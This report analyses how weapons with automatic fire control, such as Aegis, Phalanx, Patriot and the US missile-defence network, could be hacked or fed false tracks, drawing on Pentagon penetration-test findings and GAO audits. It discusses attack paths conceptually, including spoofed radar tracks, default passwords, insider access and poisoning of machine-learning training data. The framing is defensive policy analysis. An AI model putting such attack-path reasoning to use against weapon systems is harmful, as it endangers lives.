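# Cyber vulnerability of weapons with autonomous fire control and the risk of hijacking by non-state hackers

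## How fire control works and what a hijacking would require

Fire control is the part of a weapon system that tracks a target, works out where to aim, and launches or guides the weapon. It consists of sensors (usually radar), computers and the data links between them. Air and missile defence depends on it most, because a crew may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile. Several air-defence systems therefore have an automatic engagement mode, in which the computer fires at every target that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it.

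A weapon's computers can be hacked like any others. The most serious possibility is hijacking, in which someone with no authority over the weapon makes it fire or choose a target. Governments with large cyber forces are the obvious suspects, but non-state actors (insurgents, criminals, hacktivists and anyone else not acting for a government) might also attempt it. The difficulty of a hijacking depends on the steps between the first radar echo and the shot, since nearly all of them take in data that an attacker might corrupt.

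### One engagement, step by step

The Aegis Combat System defends US Navy cruisers and destroyers against aircraft and missiles, and the Navy has published an outline of how it works. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes a sequence of detection, tracking, engagement and firing that Aegis completes in seconds.

It begins with detection. A radar sends out radio pulses and receives echoes, and some of the echoes mislead. Turbulent air or a cluttered coastline can make a radar register contacts that do not exist, or miss ones that do, according to Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a serving Navy commander. (The Navy keeps the Aegis radar's error rate secret.)

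The computer then links successive echoes that fit a single moving object, merges in reports from other sensors, and stores the result as a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, motion and identity. The idea goes back to SAGE, the American continental air-defence network of the late 1950s. SAGE generated tracks from radars around the edge of the country and highlighted the defences within range, and human operators then ordered the engagements, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank. Every later step uses the track until a missile gets close enough to home on the object itself.

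Aegis next identifies each track by comparing its position, course, speed and category (air, surface or subsurface) with rules the crew loaded beforehand. It also uses the track's response to "identification friend or foe", a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Navy calls the rules doctrine statements, and Montgomery describes them as plain if-then conditions. For example, a track with an aircraft's speed and altitude and a valid military reply is probably a friendly aircraft, while a fast, inbound track that doesn't reply may be a missile. Crews write the statements for the threats they expect in a region and should revise them when the ship moves to another.

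When there are several hostile tracks and a limited stock of interceptors, the computer also has to rank the threats. In Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, the computer uses each rocket's track to predict where it will land, and the battery normally does not fire at rockets headed for open ground.

Then a person approves firing, or a rule triggers it. The weapon-control computer calculates the launch time and the point where the interceptor should meet its target, and the launcher fires. Many missiles still need guidance in flight. On Aegis ships, this comes from the Mark 99 fire-control system, which *Like a high beam in the dark* (Watermolen, 2025) describes as the last link in the defensive chain. The system illuminates the target with a radar beam, and the missile homes in on the reflection.

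### Where a person acts

In ordinary manual control, people choose the target, aim and fire. Paul Scharre uses three categories, now standard, for machines that do more of the work in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016). With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a task and then waits for approval, as in semi-automatic fire control. With a human "on the loop", the machine continues unless the operator stops it, as in automatic engagement. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can supervise the machine or intervene while it works.

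Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, is a warship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a target, then checks whether the target was destroyed. Even in manual mode, the operator fires only after the computer has identified the threat and recommended firing.

Similarly, Aegis can go from classifying a track to choosing a weapon to launching without human help, Montgomery explains, but the Navy deliberately does not let it. Crews build a pause for human consent into the doctrine statements, and a keyed switch can also disable the launchers. The operators she interviewed gave two reasons. They regard lethal force as the commanding officer's decision, and they do not trust the system enough to let it run unsupervised, partly because they do not fully understand how the doctrine statements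 interact.

One weapon can therefore fall into different categories on different days, so the selected mode matters more to the risk of hijacking than the label "autonomous weapon". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that no one can agree on what the term means. The Pentagon defines it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider this definition too broad and point out that it covers landmines and missile interceptors that have been in service for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise counts Phalanx, Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system, since under defined conditions each can select and engage targets without a human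 firing each shot.

In CNAS's framing, how much protection a human operator provides depends on the time between when a system starts to fail and when someone can correct it. An operator on the loop can intervene in principle, but first has to notice that something is wrong, and a fast weapon may have done its damage by then. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that combat conditions can make human control more theoretical than real. Even approval in advance is a weak safeguard if the operator is poorly informed. Scharre concedes in a footnote that his account of the human in the loop assumes an operator who knows enough to make an informed decision and does not approve merely as a formality.

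### Vulnerability, threat and risk

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* distinguishes between vulnerabilities, threats and risk. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to get into a system or otherwise harm it. A threat is anything that can exploit a vulnerability, on purpose or by accident. Risk depends on the threat's intent and capabilities, the vulnerabilities, and the consequences, which may be "fixable or fatal". Assessing the risk from a weapon's vulnerability therefore also requires knowing who could reach the flaw, who would want to, and what would follow.

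GAO classifies the possible harm by three properties of a secure system. Confidentiality means that only authorised users can access the information and the system, and only for authorised purposes. Integrity means that unauthorised users cannot modify or delete information. Availability means that authorised users can access information and services when they need them. An office network can lose any of these without anyone being hurt, but a weapon is a cyber-physical system, meaning that its software controls physical things, so a loss of integrity or availability can kill people.

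### Four effects, from reading to firing

An intruder in a fire-control system might read its data, stop it, feed it false data, or make it fire on command. This list runs from easiest to hardest, based on what each requires. GAO mentions effects of these kinds but does not rank them.

Reading a weapon's data breaches confidentiality but leaves the weapon working as before. The attacker needs little beyond access. The damage comes later, because stolen details of a radar's coverage or a crew's engagement rules help with every more serious kind of attack.

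Stopping the system is an attack on its availability. The attacker needs access and a way to crash or block part of the system, but not a deep understanding of how the weapon works. The crew will often notice and can restart the system or switch to another weapon. But an attacker who already has access may wait for an opportune time, as GAO observes, and an outage of a few minutes during a real raid could be long enough for an accomplice's rockets to get through.

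Feeding a system false data breaches its integrity and requires knowledge of how the system works. The data has to be plausible input for the software that receives it, match other sensors' data, and stay consistent for as long as the deception lasts. A track that jumps about, or appears on one radar but not on a neighbouring one, looks like a fault.

To make the weapon fire on command, an attacker needs all of that and must also reach the part of the system that issues launch commands and get a false command accepted as genuine. The weapon must be loaded and in a mode that permits firing. Any interlock, a device that physically prevents an action until separate conditions are met, must already be released. The crew must also not notice the intrusion before the weapon fires.

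An attacker must meet all of these conditions, so the chance of success is much lower than the chance of meeting any one of them. For example, an attacker with a one-in-three chance of beating each of five independent barriers (the figures are invented) has about a 1 in 240 chance of beating all five. The chance is higher if two barriers rely on the same computer or password, because beating one then also beats the other.

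The ranking also assumes that the attacker works through the computers. Jamming stops a radar with noise, and spoofing feeds it false data by sending false signals that it accepts as real. Neither requires breaking into a computer, so someone with the right transmitter might be able to do either.

### Why the tracks may matter more than the trigger

In automatic engagement, the rule is in effect "fire at any track with these properties", so someone who can alter the properties can influence what the weapon fires at. The resulting launch command is genuine, because the authorised computer issues it in an authorised mode, under rules the crew wrote. Passwords and codes that protect the launch command therefore do not prevent this attack.

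With a person in the loop, the same trick works less reliably, but it can still work because the officer who consents to fire is usually relying on a symbol on a screen, which shows the track. In Iraq in 2003, some Patriot crews saw missile tracks for objects that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, according to a reporter whom Montgomery quotes. These errors are evidence that a false track can reach the operators' screens, but no attacker caused them, so they are not evidence that an outsider could produce one on demand.

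A false track with no object behind it may make the defender waste an interceptor, but it gives the interceptor nothing real to hit. To destroy a particular object, the attacker needs that object to be within range and has to change how the system identifies it. If the rules also consider speed and course, the attacker must falsify those as well, but a false position or course tends to send the weapon away from the real object. The opposite deception, making a hostile track look friendly so that a defensive weapon does not fire, requires less.

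Whether deceiving a weapon counts as hijacking it depends partly on how hijacking is defined. No unauthorized person has given an order, but if the deception succeeds, an outsider has chosen the target.

### Insiders, near-siders and remote users

An attacker's access to the system determines which of these effects they can achieve. The Pentagon's testers sort attackers into three categories, which GAO repeats. An insider is an authorised user with physical access to all or part of the system. A near-sider has physical access but no authorisation, such as GAO's example of someone touring a Navy ship. A remote user has neither physical access nor authorisation.

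Non-state groups will mostly start as remote users, so keeping a weapon off the Internet, a separation called an air gap, helps to keep them out. But the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could put data into a system or take data out, includes more than network connections. USB sticks and compact discs can carry data across an air gap. Radio and radar receivers take in outside signals by design, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported in fiscal 2022 that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio could cause major disruption to missions. Weapons also rely on other systems for navigation and orders, so an attacker may be able to spoil the mission without breaking into the weapon itself.

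Attackers also differ in skill. The Pentagon sorts adversaries into four tiers, again as reported by GAO. A "nascent" attacker has little or no organised capability and knows only what is public. A "limited" one can attack easily accessible, unencrypted networks with publicly available tools. A "moderate" one writes customised malware, gets into more isolated networks and sometimes causes limited effects on critical defence infrastructure. An "advanced" one runs long operations that draw on several intelligence sources and may build up detailed technical knowledge of the target. The tiers don't separate state from non-state attackers. Still, forging a launch command in an unfamiliar weapon appears to require an advanced attacker, and most armed groups and hacktivists are least equipped for the patient intelligence-gathering involved. A cooperative insider could make up for some of that.

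### What autonomy makes worse, and what it adds

All the weaknesses described so far can exist in a weapon with very little autonomy. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines what changes as the machine takes over more of the work. It separates weaknesses that conventional weapons already have, and that autonomy makes worse, from weaknesses that are unique to autonomous weapons or especially severe in them.

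Shared software flaws are an old weakness. Identical weapons run the same software, so a flaw in one is present in all of them. Autonomy makes this worse because people are further from the machine and have less to do with it, so a flaw can go unnoticed for longer. CNAS points out that thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make the same mistake in exactly the same way, while a fleet of identical weapons could. Varying the software would limit the damage, but Vignard notes that it also makes weapons harder to test and to connect with each other. Commercial components are another old problem, and she expects it to grow because much of the technology for autonomy comes from private firms that did not design it to military standards. That technology may contain accidental errors or deliberate back doors. Jamming is also an old problem, though some people treat it as an argument for more autonomy,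 because a weapon that needs no radio link can keep working when radio links are jammed.

She regards several weaknesses as particular to autonomy. If a weapon operates out of contact, its owners may not know that someone has tampered with it. She cites Heartbleed, a flaw that sat in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it. Long deployments give an adversary more time to look for such a flaw, and the owners may have no way to repair the weapon or call it back. People also stop being a useful safety device when they cannot follow how the machine reached its answer, or cannot follow it fast enough. Operators who get used to a learning system that behaves in surprising ways can no longer rely on surprise as a warning sign.

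Her last item is machine learning. An adversary can make the software misclassify an input by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. The usual example is a doctored stop sign that a self-driving car takes for some other sign. An adversary can also tamper with the examples the software learns from. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites experiments in which a small number of poisoned examples, sometimes fewer than 50, caused targeted misbehaviour in a neural network without degrading its overall performance. An ordinary acceptance test could easily miss this kind of tampering.

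Vignard argues largely by analogy with traffic signs, stock-market crashes and the board game Go, and describes no case in which someone turned an autonomous weapon against its owner. Her argument supports the claim that more autonomy gives attackers more ways in, but doesn't show how much the risk grows. The vulnerabilities she lists also apply unevenly to air defence. An Aegis destroyer has its crew aboard, so communications silence and long periods away from operators are mainly problems for drones and loitering munitions like the Harpy. The Harpy can search for enemy radars for more than two and a half hours, and according to CNAS its operators may be unable to recall it. Data poisoning doesn't apply to doctrine statements, because people write them by hand rather than training them on data.

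Fire control is already opaque, however. The Aegis operators who distrusted their system could not say how its if-then rules would combine, even though it used no neural network. Watermolen reports that the Navy now also uses machine learning to speed up radar processing and pick out threats such as cheap drones from background noise. Machine learning is therefore involved from the start of an engagement, when tracks are created.

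## Penetration tests of American weapons

The best public evidence on how well weapons resist intruders comes from the Pentagon's penetration tests of its own weapons. In these tests, a red team (testers who have the owner's permission) tries to break into a system to see how much of it they can control. The Pentagon keeps most of the results secret, but GAO summarised tests from 2012 to 2017 in its 2018 audit. It concluded that nearly all major weapon programmes that went through operational testing in those years had "mission-critical" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could keep the weapon from doing its job.

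### What GAO reviewed and what it withheld

The Senate Armed Services Committee requested the audit when the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapon programmes. GAO's auditors read test reports on selected weapons rather than doing any hacking themselves. The selection included at least one programme from each service and a mix of types, such as aircraft, ships and communication systems. They also interviewed the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA), outside experts and nine programme offices, which manage the development of particular weapons.

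The published report doesn't name any of the weapons. GAO also left out the details of the flaws, the identities of the nine offices and the list of test reports, and it deliberately made some examples vague. Readers therefore can't tell whether a particular example comes from a warship or a radio, since GAO counts both as weapon systems. GAO promised Congress a classified briefing.

GAO's examples can't be used for statistics. GAO picked the nine offices to cover every service and to include weapons with many connections to others, not at random. It also warns that each example from the test reports is unique to one weapon. The finding that nearly all tested programmes had mission-critical vulnerabilities has broader support, though it doesn't cover untested programmes. DOT&E, which oversees the tests, stated in its 2017 annual report that they consistently found such vulnerabilities.

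### How the testers got in

A two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could see what the operators saw in real time and manipulate the system. In another test, the team displayed a pop-up message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams copied, changed or deleted data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

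The test teams succeeded with tools and techniques that ranged from "nascent" to "moderate" on the Pentagon's scale of attackers, below the top tier. In some cases, simply scanning a system to see what responded shut parts of it down, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the Internet.

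Some weapons had sensible protections that attackers could bypass through other weaknesses. One system limited each user to the functions their job required, but its internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them. This system would have met a checklist requirement for access control, which is why officials told GAO that penetration tests are a better guide to security than compliance paperwork.

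How much these tests reveal about the threat from non-state groups depends on where the testers started. One system kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders (such as visitors). GAO does not give the starting point for most of its other examples. The two-person team may have started outside the weapon's network or at a keyboard inside it, and only an attack that works from outside would be much use to an insurgent group.

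How close any team came to a hijacking is also unclear. The testers achieved the easier effects of reading data and stopping the system. Some also changed data, which an attacker would have to do to falsify a track. But GAO describes no test in which a team planted a false track or launched a weapon, and an interlock might prevent even someone with full control of a system's computers from firing. The team that took over the operators' terminals probably came closest, because an officer who consents to fire relies on what the screen shows.

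### What the operators noticed

One team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks. Another was deliberately "noisy" and still went undetected. In other tests, intrusion-detection software correctly flagged the team's activity, but the users were unaware of it. One system's warning was always red, and its operators had stopped paying attention to it. Multiple teams left traces in the system logs, which the operators did not review.

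One test team rebooted a weapon to imitate an attack that briefly disables it. The operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. A crew can therefore notice an outage without realising that someone caused it, and may then restart the weapon while the intruder still has access to it.

When operators missed an attack, the testers told them about it to see how they would respond. Operators who knew about an attack could not always respond effectively. In one test, the operators spotted the intrusion attempts themselves and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

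These failures may matter more for hijacking than the weak passwords do, because an intruder whom the crew overlooks for weeks can wait until the weapon is loaded and in a mode that permits firing.

### Why known flaws stay open

The testers sometimes used flaws that were already known. In one case, a programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the team used the same vulnerabilities to take control. Officials said that they had identified a solution but that contractor error had kept it from being put in place. In another case, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

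Even a well-run programme can leave known flaws open for a long time. Officials from one programme told GAO that they are supposed to install patches, the software updates that close flaws, within 21 days of their release. But fully testing a patch can take months, because a large weapon consists of many interdependent systems and a change to one can disrupt another. A bad patch that would be an inconvenience on an e-mail system could be catastrophic on an aircraft or missile system. In fire control, an update that delayed a calculation by a fraction of a second might make an interceptor miss. Some deployed weapons can also receive updates only when they return to specific locations.

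Patches can also help attackers. Developers of commercial software usually announce them, and GAO points out that the announcement shows attackers where the flaw is. GAO cites the 2017 attack on the credit-reporting company Equifax, which exposed personal data on more than 145 million people. A patch was available in March, but Equifax had not applied it when the attackers struck in mid-May. A weapon programme could easily take two months to test a patch.

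Before patching a weapon, programme offices have to weigh the danger that the patch will break it against the danger of running it with a known vulnerability. GAO accepts that there are valid reasons to delay or skip a patch. To exploit a known vulnerability, an attacker must also learn that the weapon contains the faulty component and find a path to it. This protects weapons better from casual hackers than from an insider, who may know both.

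### How realistic were the tests?

Many programme officials, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment, told GAO that their systems were secure. Others doubted their test results. They complained that the testers asked for details of the system's design and received more information and access than a real adversary would have.

Test organisations and NSA officials dismissed the complaint. They said that real adversaries do not face the testers' deadlines and limited funding, and that the extra information helps testers simulate moderate to advanced attackers. Most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team got only 41 hours with the system, while a determined adversary could spend months or years. One team could not attack the contractor's corporate networks, although the weapon used them, and another could not attack through classified networks.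 Testers generally did not test industrial control systems, which run machinery such as a ship's engines, and they did not look for counterfeit parts. Because they had so little time, they looked for the easiest way in and did not try to find every flaw. The tests therefore probably understate what a foreign intelligence service could do.

The reply is less convincing for insurgents or hacktivists, because extra months do not by themselves provide the design documents or physical access to a terminal that a state might obtain through espionage. The tests show that many weapons were easy to take over for someone with good access and information, but not how hard it would be for an outsider to get either. However, the officials' complaint does not excuse default passwords, since anyone can look those up.

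The tests were done on weapons still in development, so their makers had time to fix the flaws before fielding. GAO says that some of the vulnerabilities may no longer exist, which is a good reason for caution about any single example. But the programme that had fixed 1 flaw in 20 also had time. Some weapons were already in service before the Pentagon began to emphasise penetration testing, and others had gone untested because of concern that a test would interfere with operations. In 2018 the Pentagon had no permanent process for periodically assessing fielded weapons, even though their risks change as software becomes obsolete.

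A Pentagon test official objected to the nine-second password example, telling GAO that the time needed to break a password is not a useful measure of security. An adversary with months or years to spend will not care whether it takes hours or days. GAO kept the example to illustrate how easily the team got in. The official is right about patient attackers, but the point is not reassuring, because it implies that a password that took days to break would not have been much better. Breaking time does matter for attackers with brief access, such as a visitor on a ship tour who might have only seconds at an unattended terminal.

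### How the problem built up

The weaknesses that the testers found go back to how the Pentagon bought weapons. Until around 2014, it paid little attention to their cybersecurity, although it had long protected its networks and office systems. Test officials recalled that many people in the department did not think cybersecurity applied to weapons. Programme offices tried to avoid assessments, arguing that they should not be judged against cybersecurity requirements they had never received. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably has "an entire generation of systems" designed without adequate thought for cybersecurity. Adding protection later is harder and more expensive, and a well-protected new weapon may still depend on a poorly protected old one.

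Secrecy makes vulnerabilities harder to fix. According to Air Force guidance and Pentagon officials, vulnerabilities in fielded weapons are typically classified Top Secret or higher, which hides them from attackers but also from people who could use the information. Officials in charge of one heavily connected weapon told GAO that it was only as secure as its weakest link, yet they could not learn about vulnerabilities in the systems it connects to. Some experts said new weapons still contain flawed designs because their designers do not know the same designs caused problems elsewhere.

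The Pentagon had begun to change its rules by the time of the audit. In 2014, it ordered that operational tests of major weapons treat cyber threats as rigorously as other threats. In 2015, it required new weapons to keep their critical capabilities in a "degraded cyber environment". Congress told the Pentagon to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019. But the new requirements applied mainly to new programmes, so GAO expected that many years could pass before weapons from those programmes reached operational testing.

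GAO did not examine contracts in depth in 2018, but a 2021 follow-up found that some programmes' contracts left out cybersecurity requirements, or any way to verify that the contractor had met them. Contractors have little reason to build protections that their contracts don't require. More recently, GAO made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's testing policies, including that testers should have a say in how a programme plans to acquire its weapon. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The recommendations cover testing in general, but involving testers early matters for cybersecurity too, because flaws are cheaper to fix before the design is settled.

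### What the tests have found since

Pentagon networks seem to have become harder to break into. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, observes that red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access. DOT&E's fiscal 2018 report made a similar observation, calling the improvements "noteworthy and encouraging", but estimated that they were not outpacing the growing capabilities of potential adversaries (quoted in Edwards, *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*, 2019). DOT&E based its 2018 conclusions on 50 cybersecurity assessments of military commands and services, according to Route Fifty's *DOD systems tougher to crack, but still at risk* (2019).

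DOT&E gives no success rate with the newer observation, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also says in the same sentence that the red teams need more resources, so some of their difficulty may come from their own limits rather than better defences. These exercises mostly examine military commands and their networks, which may be better or worse protected than a fire-control computer.

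DOT&E's evaluations of individual systems are more relevant. In fiscal 2025, it judged the survivability of 12 systems and found six survivable, two partially survivable and four not survivable. It blamed the shortfalls primarily on cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, it had found 40 of 132 systems (30%) survivable. The rise from 30% to 50% is weak evidence of improvement because the 2025 figure covers only 12 systems. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more of the 12 would be found survivable by chance about one time in eight. Survivability also covers threats such as missiles and electronic attack, so neither figure measures cybersecurity alone.

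Testing also still has gaps. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations that year, DOT&E lacked the data to assess some aspect of performance. It rated the testing fully adequate for 16 of 26 systems. The limitations it lists include networks or subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to test, a problem GAO had described in 2018. The details are often secret. For example, testers assessed the cyber survivability of two systems on the F-22 fighter that bear on fire control: its "identification friend or foe" transponder and Link 16, a radio network through which military units share tracks. DOT&E put the results in a classified report.

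Some newer tests address weaknesses in the old ones. DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program, which pays for red teams to attack military networks during exercises and at other times, supported more than 70 assessments in fiscal 2025. Some of its operations now run for long periods, so a red team can behave more like a patient adversary. In others, known as purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together and the system's owners fix flaws in near real time, which makes the flaws less likely to remain at the next assessment. The programme also carried out six assessments of the Joint Fires Network, a system for coordinating strikes, and found potential vulnerabilities early enough for its developers to start fixing them.

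The programme also tests attacks by near-siders. In nine missions in fiscal 2025, teams examined the physical security of military facilities, and at several they found weaknesses that gave access to the computers. An air gap therefore depends on doors and guards as well as on the lack of a network connection. DOT&E does not say which facilities the teams entered, so the results do not show that an outsider could reach a missile launcher.

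Detection has improved in places. Navy ships with a cyber defence team aboard reported more incidents when red teams attacked them. DOT&E counts this as progress, presumably because crews that report more attacks miss fewer, but it also found deficiencies in how ships report and classify incidents. Radio, which DOT&E warned about in fiscal 2022, remains a difficult area. DOT&E says in its latest report that test teams need more expertise in systems that exchange vital data by radio.

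### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year and reduce bureaucracy, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on June 30, 2026, found that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Action officers, who assess individual weapon programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Their jobs are at stake, so they are not neutral witnesses, but GAO also found more concrete problems. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted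 access to test data for about two months. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified work, especially in cybersecurity, where so many of the findings are classified.

The office has since regained some of its authorised civilian posts, which fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June and rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO. (Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, of which 106 were filled.) The Cyber Assessment Program went from 10 authorised posts to 5 and back to 9. The units that oversee air, naval and land weapons remain much smaller than before the cuts. The unit for land weapons, for instance, went from 19 posts to 5 in January.

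These cuts did not directly remove the hackers who test weapons, because the military's own test organisations test individual weapons. DOT&E approves the test plans, checks whether the tests were adequate and reports the results to Congress. But testers are scarce too. In 2018, test officials told GAO that experienced staff tended to leave for much higher salaries in the private sector. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon needs more trained cyber testers and red teams to meet growing demand.

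The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the reduction is harmless, because it came from programmes being cancelled or merged. A fast-track process that lets the services field weapons without some of the usual steps is a bigger worry. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Action officers told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid certain testing requirements. A service can still test a weapon that DOT&E doesn't oversee, but no independent office then checks whether the test was hard enough.

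## Cyber testing of the US missile-defence network

Most of the tests that GAO summarised concerned one weapon at a time, but American missile defence is a network in which a weapon may act on data from a radar thousands of kilometres away. An intruder who falsified a track in one place might therefore mislead crews whose own computers were never hacked. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 annual report, describes the network and its latest cyber tests. DOT&E counts cyberattack among the network's top five challenges, as it did the year before.

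### What the network connects

The network's sensors are satellites and radars. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and a system called BOA combines their observations into track reports. Large fixed radars, such as the Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) in Alaska, track missiles heading for the United States. The AN/TPY-2 is a smaller, transportable radar that the military can place closer to launch sites.

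The network has seven weapon systems. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) protects the United States with interceptors that hit long-range missiles in space. Three others are versions of Aegis: one for ships and land bases, one to defend Guam, and one to intercept missiles in the last phase of flight. THAAD and Patriot, both land-based, protect troops, bases and allies from shorter-range missiles. The seventh, an interceptor for hypersonic gliders, is in development.

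C2BMC (Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications) connects these systems. Sensors send it track reports. It manages the tracks, gives commanders an overall picture, and directs the LRDR and AN/TPY-2 radars. It also carries cues, which are messages that give a weapon's crew and radar the expected location of a target. Aegis, THAAD and Patriot can all send cues to one another through C2BMC.

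In a June 2025 test, the LRDR tracked a target that imitated an intercontinental missile and reported it to C2BMC, which passed the data to GMD. GMD then simulated an interception.

### How a false track could spread

DOT&E has not published a scenario for an attack on the network, but the connections it describes show roughly how one could work. The LRDR could report a missile that does not exist, because someone had altered its software or because it had accepted a false signal. C2BMC would receive the track from a genuine radar over a genuine link. It might then pass the track on as a cue and direct another radar to the same patch of sky. Operators at several command posts could soon see the false missile on their displays.

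A weapon's own radar is the best local check against a false cue. When an Aegis ship receives a cue, it can search that part of the sky itself, and if it finds nothing, the crew has good reason to doubt the cue. THAAD and Patriot batteries also have radars. GMD relies on the network's shared sensors, so its main protection is that a false track in one sensor may conflict with data from the others. Satellites should detect the heat from a real intercontinental missile launch, so a radar track with no detected launch would look suspicious. The interceptor carries its own sensor, but that sensor can reveal a false target only after the defender has used the interceptor.

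Local checks become weaker as weapons rely more on distant sensors. The Pentagon is developing satellites that supply "fire-control quality data", which is precise enough to aim an interceptor, not just to guide a radar's search. A weapon can use this data to engage targets beyond its own radar's view, but its radar can't confirm that those targets exist.

Agreement between two reports is reassuring only if the reports are independent. If one station displays a track because C2BMC forwarded it from another, both stations are showing the same data. Software that combines tracks therefore must record the source of each report.

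A missing track may be harder to notice than a false one, because it leaves nothing on the screen for a crew to question. If an intruder suppressed the LRDR's report of a real missile, satellites and other radars might still detect it, but there could be less time to intercept it. A false track could also reduce that time. The AN/TPY-2 has a single antenna face and covers only one sector at a time, so searching for a nonexistent missile could use up time needed to detect or track a real one.

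If the network labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, checking with another radar is little help, because every radar in range will confirm only that something is there. The crew has to rely on coded "friend or foe" replies, flight plans and its own judgement. This danger mainly concerns Patriot and other weapons that shoot at aircraft as well as missiles. In ballistic missile defence, the more likely mistake is confusing a warhead with a decoy.

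### Cooperative and adversarial assessments

The Pentagon tests for such weaknesses in two steps. The first is a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, in which testers work with the system's owners to find as many flaws as they can. DOT&E (2014) defined its purpose as giving a comprehensive picture of the system's security in operational use. The assessment can also replace the reconnaissance a real attacker would have to do before breaking in.

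The second step is an adversarial assessment, in which a red team plays the attacker while ordinary operators try to carry out their mission, and testers measure how far the attack disrupts the mission. The red team often starts from what the cooperative assessment found, but DOT&E (2016) told testers to leave room for discovering new ways in. They should also start with methods that are hard to detect and move on to ones that are easier to detect, which shows how obvious an attack has to be before the defenders notice it.

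According to DOT&E (2018), operational testing requires both assessments, and the test environment may have to include maintainers, the help desk and other systems that exchange data with the system being tested. Federal News Network quoted Robert Behler, then head of DOT&E, as saying, "We can't test everything." Virtually all systems are open to cyberattack, so his procedures asked testers to examine how well a system keeps working and recovers after a successful attack.

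A cooperative assessment on its own can identify many flaws but gives little evidence of whether a crew would notice someone exploiting them. An adversarial assessment shows the consequences of an attack, though usually only for the few paths the red team had time to try.

### The tests of October 2024 and July 2025

In October 2024, the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which integrates the network, carried out both assessments on the LRDR and on C2BMC as configured for homeland defence. DOT&E approved the plan and observed the test. Of the year's cyber tests, this one is the most relevant to the spread of false tracks, because it covered a radar that creates tracks and the system that would pass false ones on. The Space Force had not yet formally accepted the LRDR for operations, so there was still time to fix flaws before it did.

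In July 2025, the MDA carried out both assessments on new software for the AN/TPY-2. The testers used an operational radar rather than a laboratory copy, which made the assessments more realistic. DOT&E did not observe them.

The same month, the Space Force's training and test command assessed the early-warning radar at RAF Fylingdales in northern England. DOT&E approved the plan but did not observe the test. The test covered attacks by insiders and near-siders, who are sensible attackers to consider at a staffed base that two countries use. It did not cover attacks by remote users, although most non-state groups would have to start remotely. It was also only a cooperative assessment, with no adversarial part to show whether the staff would notice an attack.

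DOT&E observed only 5 of the 22 missile-defence tests and exercises that it lists for the year. Of the 17 it missed, 11 took place in or before May 2025, the month the cuts to its staff were ordered. The cuts are therefore not an obvious explanation for its absence in July, even though it came after them.

### What is secret and what nobody has measured

DOT&E's public chapter gives no results from any of the three tests, including whether the testers got in, what they could change, or whether the operators noticed. DOT&E planned to provide more information in a classified report in February 2026. The public chapter therefore shows that the Pentagon tested these systems, but not whether they are secure or easy to break into.

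The more serious gap is a lack of test data. According to DOT&E, the network has an "extensive cyber-attack surface" that nobody has yet rigorously tested across the whole system in realistic conditions. DOT&E wants testers to attack several elements at once while military operators run them, because only such tests can identify the full effect of a cyberattack on the mission. The MDA has struggled to carry out these tests on the planned scale because other tests ran late, some elements were unavailable, and the agency decided that other elements were untestable in their current configuration.

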